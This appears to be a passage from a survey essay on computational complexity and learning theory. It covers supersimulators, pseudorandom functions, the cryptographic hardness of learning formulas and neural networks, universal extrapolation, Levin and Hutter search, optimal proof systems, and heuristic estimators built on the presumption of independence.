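In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) fix the function first and prove that every function has a "supersimulator", a predictor that even polynomially larger tests cannot distinguish from the function.

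In outline, suppose the tests may have up to s^100 gates, where s is the size of the predictor, and the allowed difference is 0.1. If some test shows a larger difference, we use it to correct the predictor. Each correction makes the predictor much larger, so the tests it must pass can be much larger too. But each correction also lowers the average squared error by at least 0.01, and the error starts at no more than 0.25. We can therefore make at most 25 corrections, so one of the first 26 predictors must pass.

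Which of them passes depends on the function, and *Supersimulators* guarantees only that s is between n and n^(10^300) for n-bit questions, which is technically polynomial in n. Kosoy's first existence proof uses the same kind of argument and also does not identify which budgets are good. According to a related 2024 result described in *Supersimulators*, choosing the neural network of a given size with the lowest squared error automatically gives multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

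A supersimulator is the closest counterpart to an optimal estimator in this literature, but its allowed difference ε has to stay fixed as n grows. The exponent in the general bound on s is 100^(1/ε²), so if ε shrinks like 1/n, the bound is no longer polynomial. Kosoy's result for the hard-core bits requires a negligible error.

Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study what a small circuit can learn about an unknown yes-or-no function from a fixed number of random inputs and their answers. They prove that any property such a circuit can test for is nearly equivalent to one that depends only on the share of yes answers in each of a limited number of easily recognised classes of inputs.

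## What does cryptography show that no fast learner can predict?

Suppose a short, fast program answers every question of some kind, and a forecaster has already seen a million of its answers. If one-way functions exist, there are programs of this sort for which those answers give a fast forecaster no noticeable help in predicting the next one.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the values quickly. Without the key, no fast test can distinguish the function from one whose values are all chosen by coin flips, even if the test chooses which values to see. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1984), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such a family from a pseudorandom generator that turns k bits into 2k bits.

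Their construction is a tree with the key at the top. Each string has two children, the left and right halves of the generator's output on that string. To find the function's value at x, one starts at the key and reads the bits of x in order, going left for a 0 and right for a 1. After k steps this leads to a k-bit string, whose first bit can serve as the answer to a yes-or-no question. With a 128-bit key, the bottom row has 2^128 strings, but finding any one of them takes only 128 runs of the generator.

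The proof is another hybrid argument, which replaces the strings in the tree with coin flips one level at a time and computes the levels below with the generator. This starts with the real function, where only the key is random, and ends with a random function, where the whole bottom row is random. If a test that queries q values has an advantage of ε, at least one of the k replacements must change its chance of accepting by at least ε/k. That replacement affects the test's queries through at most q pairs of strings, so replacing these pairs one by one gives a test for a single output of the generator, with an advantage of at least ε/(kq). This advantage must be negligible if the generator is secure, and since k and q grow only polynomially, ε must be negligible too.

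### Why more examples do not help

Suppose a fast learner could study some values of a pseudorandom function and then correctly guess its value at another random point 51% of the time. We could use the learner to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, by supplying the values it queries and checking its guess. On a random function, the guess would be right half the time, unless the learner had already seen that point. With a million examples and 128-bit points, the chance of that is about 3 × 10^(−33). The test would therefore have an advantage of about 1%, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

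Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give this proof for any advantage of at least one over a polynomial. The proof holds whether the examples are random or chosen, and whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes.

The examples contain enough information to predict new points, but a fast learner lacks the computing time to use it. A learner with unlimited time can check all 2^128 keys against the examples and keep one that fits them all. A key that is wrong at more than 1% of points fits m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. With 9,333 examples, the chance that any such key fits them all is less than 1%, so this learner almost certainly gets at least 99% of new points right. A fast learner with a million examples still does no better than a coin flip.

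### Formulas and finite automata

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that much simpler rules can also be hard to learn. A Boolean formula combines its inputs with AND, OR and NOT, and can't reuse an intermediate result without computing it again. A finite automaton reads its input once, from left to right, with a fixed number of internal states. Kearns and Valiant proved that no fast algorithm can learn either class from random examples under every distribution, if any one of three problems is hard:

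- inverting the RSA cipher;
- recognising squares modulo a product of two unknown primes;
- factoring a product of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4.

In RSA, the public key consists of a number N and an exponent e, and a message x is encrypted as the remainder when x^e is divided by N. With N = 33 and e = 7, the message 5 becomes 14. The learner is given encrypted messages and must predict whether each original was odd. Anyone can produce solved examples by choosing messages and encrypting them, so a successful learner would provide an attack that needs only the public key. Even accuracy slightly better than chance would be enough, because cryptographers know how to turn it into full decryption.

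The proof also needs a small formula that computes the right answer. Each example therefore includes the encrypted message and the results of squaring it repeatedly, here 14, 31 and 4. The added numbers reveal nothing, since anyone can compute them. The secret exponent for this key is 3, so the formula multiplies the first two numbers, 14 × 31 = 434, and takes the remainder, which is 5. Polynomial-size formulas can do such multiplications even for large keys. For automata, each example repeats its input many times, so the automaton can read one bit it needs on each pass.

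In 1987 Dana Angluin found a fast algorithm that learns any finite automaton if it can ask for the answers to inputs of its choice as well as seeing random examples. Kearns and Valiant's result for single automata therefore applies only to learners restricted to random examples. Angluin and Kharitonov proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under the same three assumptions, no fast learner can learn Boolean formulas, or intersections of several automata, even if it can choose inputs.

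### Lattices, random constraints and small neural networks

A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and break RSA, so later results often rely on lattice problems. Oded Regev introduced the most widely used of these, learning with errors, in 2005. The secret is a list of numbers modulo q. Each example gives a random list of the same length, and the sum modulo q of its numbers times the matching numbers in the secret, with a small error added. If q is 17 and the secret is (3, 5), the list (4, 2) gives 12 + 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17, and an error of 1 would make the example give 6. A learner could find the secret by solving linear equations if there were no errors, but a fast learner that worked despite them would yield a fast quantum algorithm for the worst cases of certain lattice problems.

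In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) proved a similar result for one artificial neuron that applies a periodic function, such as the cosine, to a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and each label has a little noise. The result depends on this noise, because a standard lattice algorithm can learn some of these neurons when the noise is exponentially small. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum. Enough of these units can approximate a cosine.

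The noise is unnecessary for networks with two hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) uses learning with rounding, which rounds each sum instead of adding an error to it, so every label is an exact function of the input. The result also covers networks with one hidden layer if the inputs are random bits instead of normally distributed numbers. Very narrow networks are easier to learn. In 2023 Sitan Chen and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for noise-free networks that have one hidden layer, a fixed number of ReLU units and normally distributed inputs.

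Another group of results relies on random constraint problems. In K-SAT, each constraint names K yes-or-no variables and rules out one combination of their values. A random list with enough constraints almost certainly has no solution, but certifying this quickly seems hard. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed that if it is hard, then so is learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs. They turned the constraints into labelled examples. If the constraints have a solution, a small DNF formula fits all the labels, but for a random list the labels behave like coin flips. A learner that predicts well only in the first case would give a quick way to certify that a random list has no solution.

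These assumptions are less secure than those about factoring. In 2014, Daniely, Nati Linial and Shalev-Shwartz made a broader assumption about random constraints, which Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer disproved the next year. Their attack does not apply to the 2016 assumption.

All these results cover learners that may output any fast program as their hypothesis. Other hardness results require the hypothesis to have a particular form, so they are much weaker evidence that prediction is hard. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed that finding a two-term DNF formula is hard unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems quickly. But "(a and b) or (c and d)" is equivalent to "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", and rules of the second form are easy to learn.

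| Rule to learn | Problem assumed hard | Hypothesis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom function | Inverting some one-way function | Any | Random or chosen |
| Boolean formula | RSA, squares or factoring | Any | Random or chosen |
| Finite automaton | RSA, squares or factoring | Any | Random only |
| DNF formula | Refuting random K-SAT | Any | Random |
| One periodic neuron, noisy labels | Worst-case lattice problems | Any | Random, normal distribution |
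| One hidden layer, noisy labels | Worst-case lattice problems | Any | Random, normal distribution |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels | Learning with rounding | Any | Random, normal distribution |
| DNF formula with two terms | NP problems | Two-term DNF only | Random |

### What a fast forecaster could do without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) argued in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that if one-way functions don't exist, a single fast algorithm can extrapolate data from any fast random source without knowing the source. They called this universal extrapolation and wrote that it is possible "precisely when cryptography is not".

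Their method is a fast version of Solomonoff's. Run a universal machine for T steps on coin flips, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. After seeing x, the forecaster gives the next bit a probability of

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

of being 1.

Suppose an s-bit program generates the data. The coin flips begin with that program with probability 2^(−s), so M(x) is at least 2^(−s) times the source's probability of x. Encoding the whole sequence with these forecasts therefore takes at most s more bits on average than encoding it with the source's true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program and a million bits of data, that is at most 0.001 extra bits per forecast. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared error is then at most 0.00035 higher than that of someone who knows the source.

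The hard part is computing M(x), which requires counting the coin-flip sequences that lead to x. Impagliazzo and Levin take a random set of 2^r sequences and look for one that produces x. If such sequences are rare, only a large set is likely to contain one, so they estimate M(x) as 2^(−r) for the smallest r that works. For each x, the estimate is within a factor of eight of M(x) for at least two-thirds of the random choices. Searching the set amounts to inverting a function that is easy to compute, and if one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm can do this for typical data. Their main proposition improves the accuracy to any chosen factor 1 + ε, but they left the details to a final version of the paper.

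### From extrapolation to learning

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied the missing proof and used extrapolation to solve standard learning problems. The learner treats the questions and answers it has seen as one sequence and extrapolates the answer to the next question.

Extrapolation produces a sample from the right distribution, which isn't always the best guess. If two-thirds of the answers are 1 and the rest are 0, a learner that answers 1 with probability 2/3 is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, while a learner that always answers 1 is right with probability 2/3. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore draw many possible answers to the same question and take the most common one. The share of 1s among these draws also estimates the probability of a 1, which a forecaster needs.

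If the hidden part of the source has s bits, their learner needs about s/ε² examples to come within ε of the best possible success rate, and no method can beat this by more than a constant factor. They also prove that several kinds of average-case learning are equivalent. If fast algorithms that may choose their examples can guess the values of every randomly chosen fast function slightly better than a coin flip, then there are no one-way functions, and fast algorithms can do nearly as well as possible from random examples alone.

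The guarantee covers typical sources from a fast random process. The learner may take exponentially long if the source contains a secret that is easy to describe but takes a very long time to compute, such as the output of a short program that runs for 2^s steps. A fast process has at most a negligible chance of producing such a secret, but a slow one could.

### The shortest fast program

A string has a high M(x) if a short, fast program prints it, so extrapolation is closely related to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves the equivalence mentioned earlier, that one-way functions exist if and only if this length is mildly hard to compute. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets the length wrong for at least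 a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

The proof of one direction uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program, and outputs ℓ and the program's result. Anyone who can invert this function can find the shortest program for a string z by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inverter might fail on rare outputs, but no n-bit string is very rare, because each has a program at most a constant c bits longer than itself and so comes up with probability at least 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial. An inverter that almost always succeeds therefore finds the length of the shortest program for nearly all strings.

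In the other direction, an algorithm that computes the length correctly for every string can recognise a pseudorandom generator's outputs, because the outputs have short programs and random strings don't. But an algorithm that is right for most strings could still be wrong for all the outputs, which are usually a tiny minority of strings. Liu and Pass construct a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that the algorithm can't be wrong for nearly all the outputs.

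Many later papers describe one-way functions in similar terms. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when symmetry of information fails on average, meaning that describing one string and then using it to describe a second can take noticeably more bits than describing the two together. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) shows that if one-way puzzles exist, even a quantum computer couldn't extrapolate every fast quantum source. One-way puzzles are problems that a quantum computer can generate together with their solutions but can't solve from the problem alone.

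Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, study the task of distinguishing sets of examples whose labels an s-bit program predicts almost perfectly from those whose labels no program of up to σ × s bits predicts much better than a coin flip. Let ℓ be, roughly, the number of bits of help needed to draw each example. NP is hard on average exactly when this task is hard on average for a σ slightly below ℓ, and one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average for a σ equal to a large constant times ℓ. Closing the narrow gap between these two values of σ would rule out Pessiland, the world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima think this will take new ideas.

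In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) make the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest fast program for every string. Under this assumption, one algorithm can extrapolate sequences from every fast source, including sources whose secrets no fast process could have produced.

They also prove a result that needs no assumption. For any fixed accuracy, they construct a series of polynomial-time algorithms for predicting the next bit. If any fast algorithm comes close to a source's true probabilities at nearly every position, so does one in the series. The series resembles an optimal estimator, but it guarantees nothing for sources that no fast algorithm can predict closely, whereas an optimal estimator must still give the best available forecasts for them.

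### What follows for mathematical questions

An optimal estimator can exist even when learning is hard. Suppose each question lists some values of a pseudorandom function with a random key and asks for the value at a new point. As with the hard-core bits, a constant forecast of 1/2 is optimal, but it gives no information about the answer. If half the questions are of this kind and the other half are recognisably easy, the optimal estimator answers the easy ones exactly and has an average squared error of 1/8.

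If each size instead has one fixed key, the best forecast depends on how much advice the estimators may use. With k bits of advice, an estimator can store the key and make no errors. About log k bits are too few to store it, and for almost every choice of keys, 1/2 is still optimal compared with other estimators that have equally little advice.

These questions are mathematical, since "some key fits these values and gives a 1 at this point" is a claim about finitely many strings, which ZFC proves or disproves. So if one-way functions exist, there are mathematical questions that a slow search could answer but on which no fast forecaster does noticeably better than 1/2.

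But cryptographers designed these questions to be unpredictable and chose the distribution they come from. Nobody has shown that predicting the distant digits of pi, or the first digits of the numbers in the Benford test, would break a cipher. A class of rules can also be hard to learn in general even if the rules that come up in practice are easy to learn. Goldberg and colleagues make this point about machine learning. Its practical success doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because nobody has shown that its algorithms can learn every small circuit.

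The converse results also have limited consequences for mathematics. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast forecaster could extrapolate from a source that generates random proofs and lists the theorems they prove, because such a source runs quickly. The forecaster could learn which kinds of theorem the source tends to produce. But universal extrapolation gives no guarantee for the first digits of 3↑^n 3, because no known fast source produces the correct digits.

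## Is there one best algorithm, or one best proof system, for mathematical questions?

An optimal estimator has to be about as accurate as every other fast algorithm. If we want exact answers instead, we can compare algorithms by speed and ask whether a single program answers every question of some kind about as quickly as any other program does. Leonid Levin found such a program for questions whose answers are easy to check. Nobody knows whether one exists for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is a theorem.

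### Universal search

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) is a two-page paper best known for its independent discovery of NP-completeness. It considers problems where, given x, the task is to find some y of similar length that passes a quick test. One example is finding a factor of 7614829, since a single division checks any proposed factor. Levin's second theorem, which he states without proof, is that every such problem has an algorithm with the best possible running time, apart from a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of x.

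The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. It tests each output as it appears and stops at the first one that passes. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the fractions at or below 1.

In practice the search can proceed in rounds. In round i, it runs each program of length l < i bits from the start for 2^(i−l) steps, including testing time. Round i takes at most 2^i steps, and rounds 1 through i together take fewer than 2^(i+1).

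If a 100-bit program finds an answer and tests it in 1,000 steps, the search ends by round 110, which gives the program 2^10 = 1,024 steps. The search takes at most 2^111 steps in total, or about 80 quadrillion years at a billion steps a second. It takes at most about 4 × 2^100 times as long as this program, however hard the question. The same argument works for every other program, with its own length in place of 100.

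The factor can be close to 2^l if only one program of that length is any good, because the search has no way to identify that program in advance. The factor may be much smaller if a shorter program does nearly as well.

The search needs a quick test for checking each program's answer. If the question is "Is 7614829 prime?", a program that prints "yes" finishes almost at once, but the search cannot check that answer quickly unless it already has a fast primality test. The search also never stops if no solution exists. But if P equals NP, it already finds a solution to every solvable NP problem in polynomial time, even though nobody knows which of its programs produces the solutions.

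### Searching for proofs of speed

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the test of each output with a proof that the program is correct. The user supplies any correct program for the problem, however slow. The algorithm then divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% on listing all proofs in a formal system, and keeps those showing that some program always gives the same output as the original within a stated time limit.
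- It spends 10% on calculating what those limits are for the question at hand.
- It spends 80% on running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time.

If a program has a provable time limit t(x), Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c don't depend on the question x. The 5 comes from the third task. Its last run is at most twice as long as t(x), and the earlier runs together take no longer than the last, which makes 4 × t(x) steps at 80% of full speed.

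The exponential factor is now in d and c. The constant d is proportional to 2^l, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the limit, which is usually short. The constant c is proportional to 2 raised to the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of c is more than 10^300 steps.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations by the school method. If an unknown method provably took only n² log n operations, up to a constant factor, Hutter's algorithm would match it without being given the method. No such method exists, because OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. If Hutter's formal system can express the proof of the upper bound, then his algorithm, given only the school method, takes at most a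 constant times n^2.26 operations once n is large enough.

Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that are correct but have no proof of it. This restriction is needed in general, because Manuel Blum proved that for some problems every correct program has a much faster alternative. It is harder to determine whether a particular kind of mathematical question has an algorithm that matches the speed of all correct programs, including those that nobody can prove correct.

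### Proof systems and acceptors

Most research on this question concerns tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their variables, such as "p or not p". A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations of truth values to check. If a formula isn't a tautology, a single combination that makes it false is a short certificate of that, and universal search can look for one. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every tautology.

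Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system for tautologies as a fast procedure for checking proofs, in which a formula has an accepted proof exactly when it is a tautology. The definition is very broad. For a formula with 100 variables, a proof could be a complete table of all 2^100 cases, a derivation from textbook axioms, or a proof in ZFC that the formula is a tautology.

A proof system P p-simulates another system Q if a polynomial-time algorithm turns every Q-proof into a P-proof of the same formula. P is p-optimal if it p-simulates every proof system for tautologies. P is optimal, a weaker property, if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system, even if nobody can find them quickly.

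An acceptor is an algorithm that halts on every tautology and runs forever on every other formula. It is optimal if, for every other acceptor, its running time on each tautology is at most a polynomial in the formula's length and the other acceptor's running time on that formula. We can't build an optimal acceptor by running all programs in parallel and halting when the first one halts, because some programs halt on formulas that aren't tautologies.

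### Why the two questions are the same

Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories*, proved that tautologies have an optimal acceptor if and only if they have a p-optimal proof system.

Suppose P is a p-optimal proof system. Given a formula t, we use universal search to look for a P-proof of t, and halt if we find one. Universal search works here because P-proofs are easy to check. Its running time is at most polynomial in that of any other acceptor M. The record of M's run on t can serve as a proof of t, because the record can be checked step by step and M halts only on tautologies. These records therefore form a proof system, which P p-simulates. So some program runs M on t, writes down the record and translates it into a P-proof, all in time polynomial in M's running time. Universal search is slower than that program by at most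 a constant factor.

Now suppose instead that M is an optimal acceptor, and let Q be any proof system. For each n, we can write a formula R_n, of length polynomial in n, which expresses that no n-bit Q-proof proves a formula that can be false. Every R_n is a tautology because Q proves only tautologies. Changing M to recognise these formulas by their form and accept them immediately gives another correct acceptor. M is optimal, so it must also accept every R_n in polynomial time.

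We can then define a system P in which a proof of t consists of the program that checks Q-proofs, an n-bit Q-proof of t, and the record of M accepting R_n. P proves only tautologies, because M's acceptance shows that every formula with an n-bit Q-proof is a tautology. Anyone with a Q-proof can run M on R_n and attach the record, so P p-simulates Q. The same P works for every Q, and each P-proof only has to establish that Q is reliable for proofs of one length.

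### Short proofs of consistency

Krajíček and Pudlák's own proof uses statements about consistency instead of R_n. Let Con_S(n) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in the theory S has length n or less. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory S of reasonable strength can't prove that Con_S(n) holds for all n. It can prove Con_S(n) for each particular n by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n.

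Pavel Pudlák showed that a sufficiently strong theory has much shorter proofs of its own statements Con(n). Their length is polynomial in n, and an algorithm can write them in polynomial time. It is much less clear whether one theory has short proofs of these statements for every other consistent theory. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that an optimal proof system exists if and only if some true theory T with finitely many axioms has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent theory S with finitely many axioms. A p-optimal system exists if and only if, for some such T and every such S, an algorithm can also write these proofs in polynomial time.

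Krajíček and Pudlák conjecture that there is no such T. If T were a modest theory with small polynomials, it would achieve a finite version of David Hilbert's programme, which aimed to justify all of mathematics by elementary means. For any given T, a natural candidate for a counterexample S is T plus the axiom that T is consistent.

According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), if no optimal proof system exists, then one fixed series of theories is hard for every proof system. Each theory in the series adds a single axiom to a weak form of arithmetic. For any proof system, all but finitely many of these theories would then have finite consistency statements without polynomial-size proofs in that system.

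### What would settle the question

Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a p-optimal system exists if E = NE, where E and NE are the counterparts of P and NP with time 2^(O(m)) for inputs of m bits. Suppose the input is n, written in binary with m digits. A proof of a contradiction in S with n symbols then has about 2^m symbols, so deciding whether one exists is in NE. If E = NE, some algorithm decides this in time 2^(O(m)), which is polynomial in n. T can include an axiom that this algorithm is correct, and the record of its run then gives a short proof of Con_S(n).

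Similarly, an optimal system exists if NE = coNE, where coNE is the class of questions whose "no" answers have certificates of the NE kind. Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán later weakened both conditions by replacing 2^(O(m)) with 2^(O(2^m)). Most complexity theorists doubt even these weaker conditions, but P = NP would imply E = NE. A proof that no p-optimal system exists would therefore prove P ≠ NP, and a proof that no optimal system exists would prove NP ≠ coNP.

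If there is no p-optimal system, for every acceptor for tautologies there is another that is faster by more than any polynomial on infinitely many tautologies. Researchers also couldn't settle whether NP = coNP by studying a single system, which an optimal system would let them do.

In 2007 Cook and Jan Krajíček showed that one bit of advice for each proof length is enough to construct an optimal proof system. Each proof is padded so that its length encodes a program f and a number n. The advice bit for that length records whether f outputs only tautologies on all inputs of n bits. If so, the system accepts f's output as proved. The construction doesn't require a way to compute the bit, just as Kosoy's doesn't require a way to compute the advice that specifies the best program.

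### Why a few errors help

Hirsch and Itsykson proved in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (2009) that optimal acceptors exist if they may flip coins and make a small share of errors. They later extended this work with Ivan Monakhov and Alexander Smal.

Their acceptor must still halt on every tautology. A fast sampler supplies formulas that are not tautologies, for example by choosing values for the variables and then building a formula that those values make false. The user chooses a number d, and the acceptor's chance of wrongly halting may exceed 1/4 on fewer than one in d of the sampled formulas.

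The construction runs several programs in parallel on the given formula. When one of them halts after T steps, the acceptor tests the program before relying on its result. It draws many formulas from the sampler, runs the program repeatedly on each one for T steps each time, and counts how often the program halts. If the program halts too often, the acceptor rejects it and continues until another program halts. Without the limit of T steps, the test would never finish, because a good program never halts on most of these formulas.

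A program that only just meets the error limit might fail this test by bad luck. Hirsch and Itsykson therefore first make any allowed program more reliable by running many copies of it and halting when three-eighths of them have halted. On a tautology, at least half the copies halt within the program's median time, while on most other formulas no more than a quarter ever halt, so with enough copies, the result is almost always right.

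On every tautology, the resulting acceptor's median time is at most polynomial in d, in the formula's length, and in the median time of any rival that meets a somewhat stricter error limit. The error guarantee, however, covers only an average over the sampler's formulas.

The acceptor requires an enormous amount of computation. With the published settings, for 1,000-bit formulas and d = 1,000, it tests a program on about 38 million formulas and runs it about 250 billion times on each. It also considers only the first log* n programs, where log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For formulas of up to 65,536 bits, that is at most four programs. The guarantee for any particular rival applies only once n is large enough for the acceptor to consider it.

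Allowing errors helps because sampling can estimate how often a program is wrong, but no finite number of samples can show that it is never wrong. The estimator in Kosoy's Theorem 5.2 also relies on such estimates when it chooses a program by its measured error. The two approaches have a similar drawback. When a heuristic acceptor halts, it hasn't proved the formula, and someone who knows its weaknesses could give it a false formula that it would accept but that the sampler almost never produces.

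### The question in 2025 and 2026

Every non-empty problem in NP has an optimal proof system, because the certificates themselves serve as proofs, and every non-empty problem in P has a p-optimal one. Nobody knows of a problem outside NP that has an optimal system, but Yijia Chen, Jörg Flum and Moritz Müller proved that at least one exists in NE if Lutz's hypothesis that NP is not small is true. Messner proved in 1999 that some very hard problems have no optimal system, including every problem to which all of coNE reduces.

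Recent work has mostly shown which arguments can't settle the question. An argument that would still hold if all algorithms could consult the same oracle can't prove a statement that fails for some oracle. Krajíček and Pudlák already gave an oracle for which no optimal system exists. Fabian Egidy and Christian Glaßer went further in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024), with an oracle for which no problem in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal system, even though the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Egidy (2026), in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, added two more. Together with a 1975 oracle by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, they cover all four combinations:

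| Oracle | Polynomial hierarchy | Proof systems for problems in PSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Baker, Gill and Solovay | Collapses | All have p-optimal systems |
| Egidy and Glaßer | Doesn't collapse | None outside NP has an optimal system |
| Egidy's first | Collapses | None outside NP has an optimal system |
| Egidy's second | Doesn't collapse | All have p-optimal systems |

Recognizing tautologies is a problem in PSPACE, so knowing whether the hierarchy collapses would settle the question for tautologies only if combined with a non-relativizing argument, meaning one that does not hold relative to every oracle.

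Another approach is to look for a recursive jump operator, an algorithm that takes any proof system for tautologies and produces a second system that the first can't simulate. Such an algorithm would show that no system is optimal. Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, constructs an oracle relative to which neither an optimal system nor a recursive jump operator exists. So every proof system may have a better one, even if there is no general method for finding it. Egidy shows that such a method does exist for the very hard problems in Messner's theorem.

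None of the AI-found proofs that Aaronson described in late November 2026 concerns optimal proof systems. A proof that tautologies have no optimal proof system would have settled P versus NP, which was still open in early December. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that alone might not settle whether tautologies have an optimal proof system. Relative to Egidy's second oracle, P and NP differ and tautologies still have a p-optimal proof system.

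## Can good estimates be made from structure alone, without solved examples?

The algorithm A_{L,T}, which passes the generalized Benford test, and Kosoy's sampling estimator both learn from questions whose answers are already known. Mathematicians often estimate from the form of the question instead. For example, the 24% estimate for the licence plate came from the density of primes and a few divisions, not from a record of earlier plates.

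### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule behind many such estimates. If we know the probabilities of two events but not how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability that both occur, and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

Take a random 3-SAT formula with 20 yes-or-no variables and 60 clauses. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three of the variables, so a random assignment of values satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, an assignment satisfies all 60 with probability (7/8)^60, or about one in 3,000. The formula should therefore have about

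2^20 × (7/8)^60 ≈ 348

satisfying assignments. This is exactly the average over all random formulas of this size, but for any particular formula it is only a first guess.

Suppose we notice that one clause is "a or b or c" and another is "not a or d or e". They can't both fail, because the first fails only if a is false and the second only if a is true. So the probability that both hold is 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 48/64, instead of the 49/64 we got by assuming independence, and the estimate falls to about 341.

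Some connections matter more. A variable appears in nine clauses on average. If one appears in nine and never with a "not", making it true satisfies all nine, while making it false leaves each with a 3/4 chance of being satisfied. All nine therefore hold with probability (1 + 0.75^9)/2 ≈ 0.538, compared with (7/8)^9 ≈ 0.301 under independence. If we still presume that everything else is independent, the estimate rises from 348 to about 621 without our testing any assignments.

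An estimate can be badly wrong if it overlooks a connection. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many twin primes, and the known corrections raise their expected number by only about 32%. But it also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Once we notice that one number in each such pair is even, the estimate falls to a single pair, 2 and 3.

A subtler case is a³ + b³ = c³. The presumption predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. However, every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. This argument lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore warn that their probabilities cover only chance, not the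 possibility that someone will find a new argument.

### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator would do for weaker arguments what a proof system does for proofs. It is an efficient program that takes a quantity Y and a list of arguments A, and returns an estimate G(Y | A). It doesn't have to find the arguments itself. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
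- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Once the list includes a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments the list contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- The estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates, unless an argument connects X and Y.

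They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they state the ones about irrelevance and independence only informally. Their best attempt tracks any correlations identified in the arguments, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Not every argument has to improve the estimate, because even a valid one can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually succeed.

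It is also hard to combine arguments that point to different answers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the permanent as an example. For a 2 × 2 matrix, one simple estimate is half the product of the row sums, another is half the product of the column sums, and a third is one-eighth of the square of the sum of all four entries. Linear regression combines the three to minimise the average squared error over matrices with normally distributed entries.

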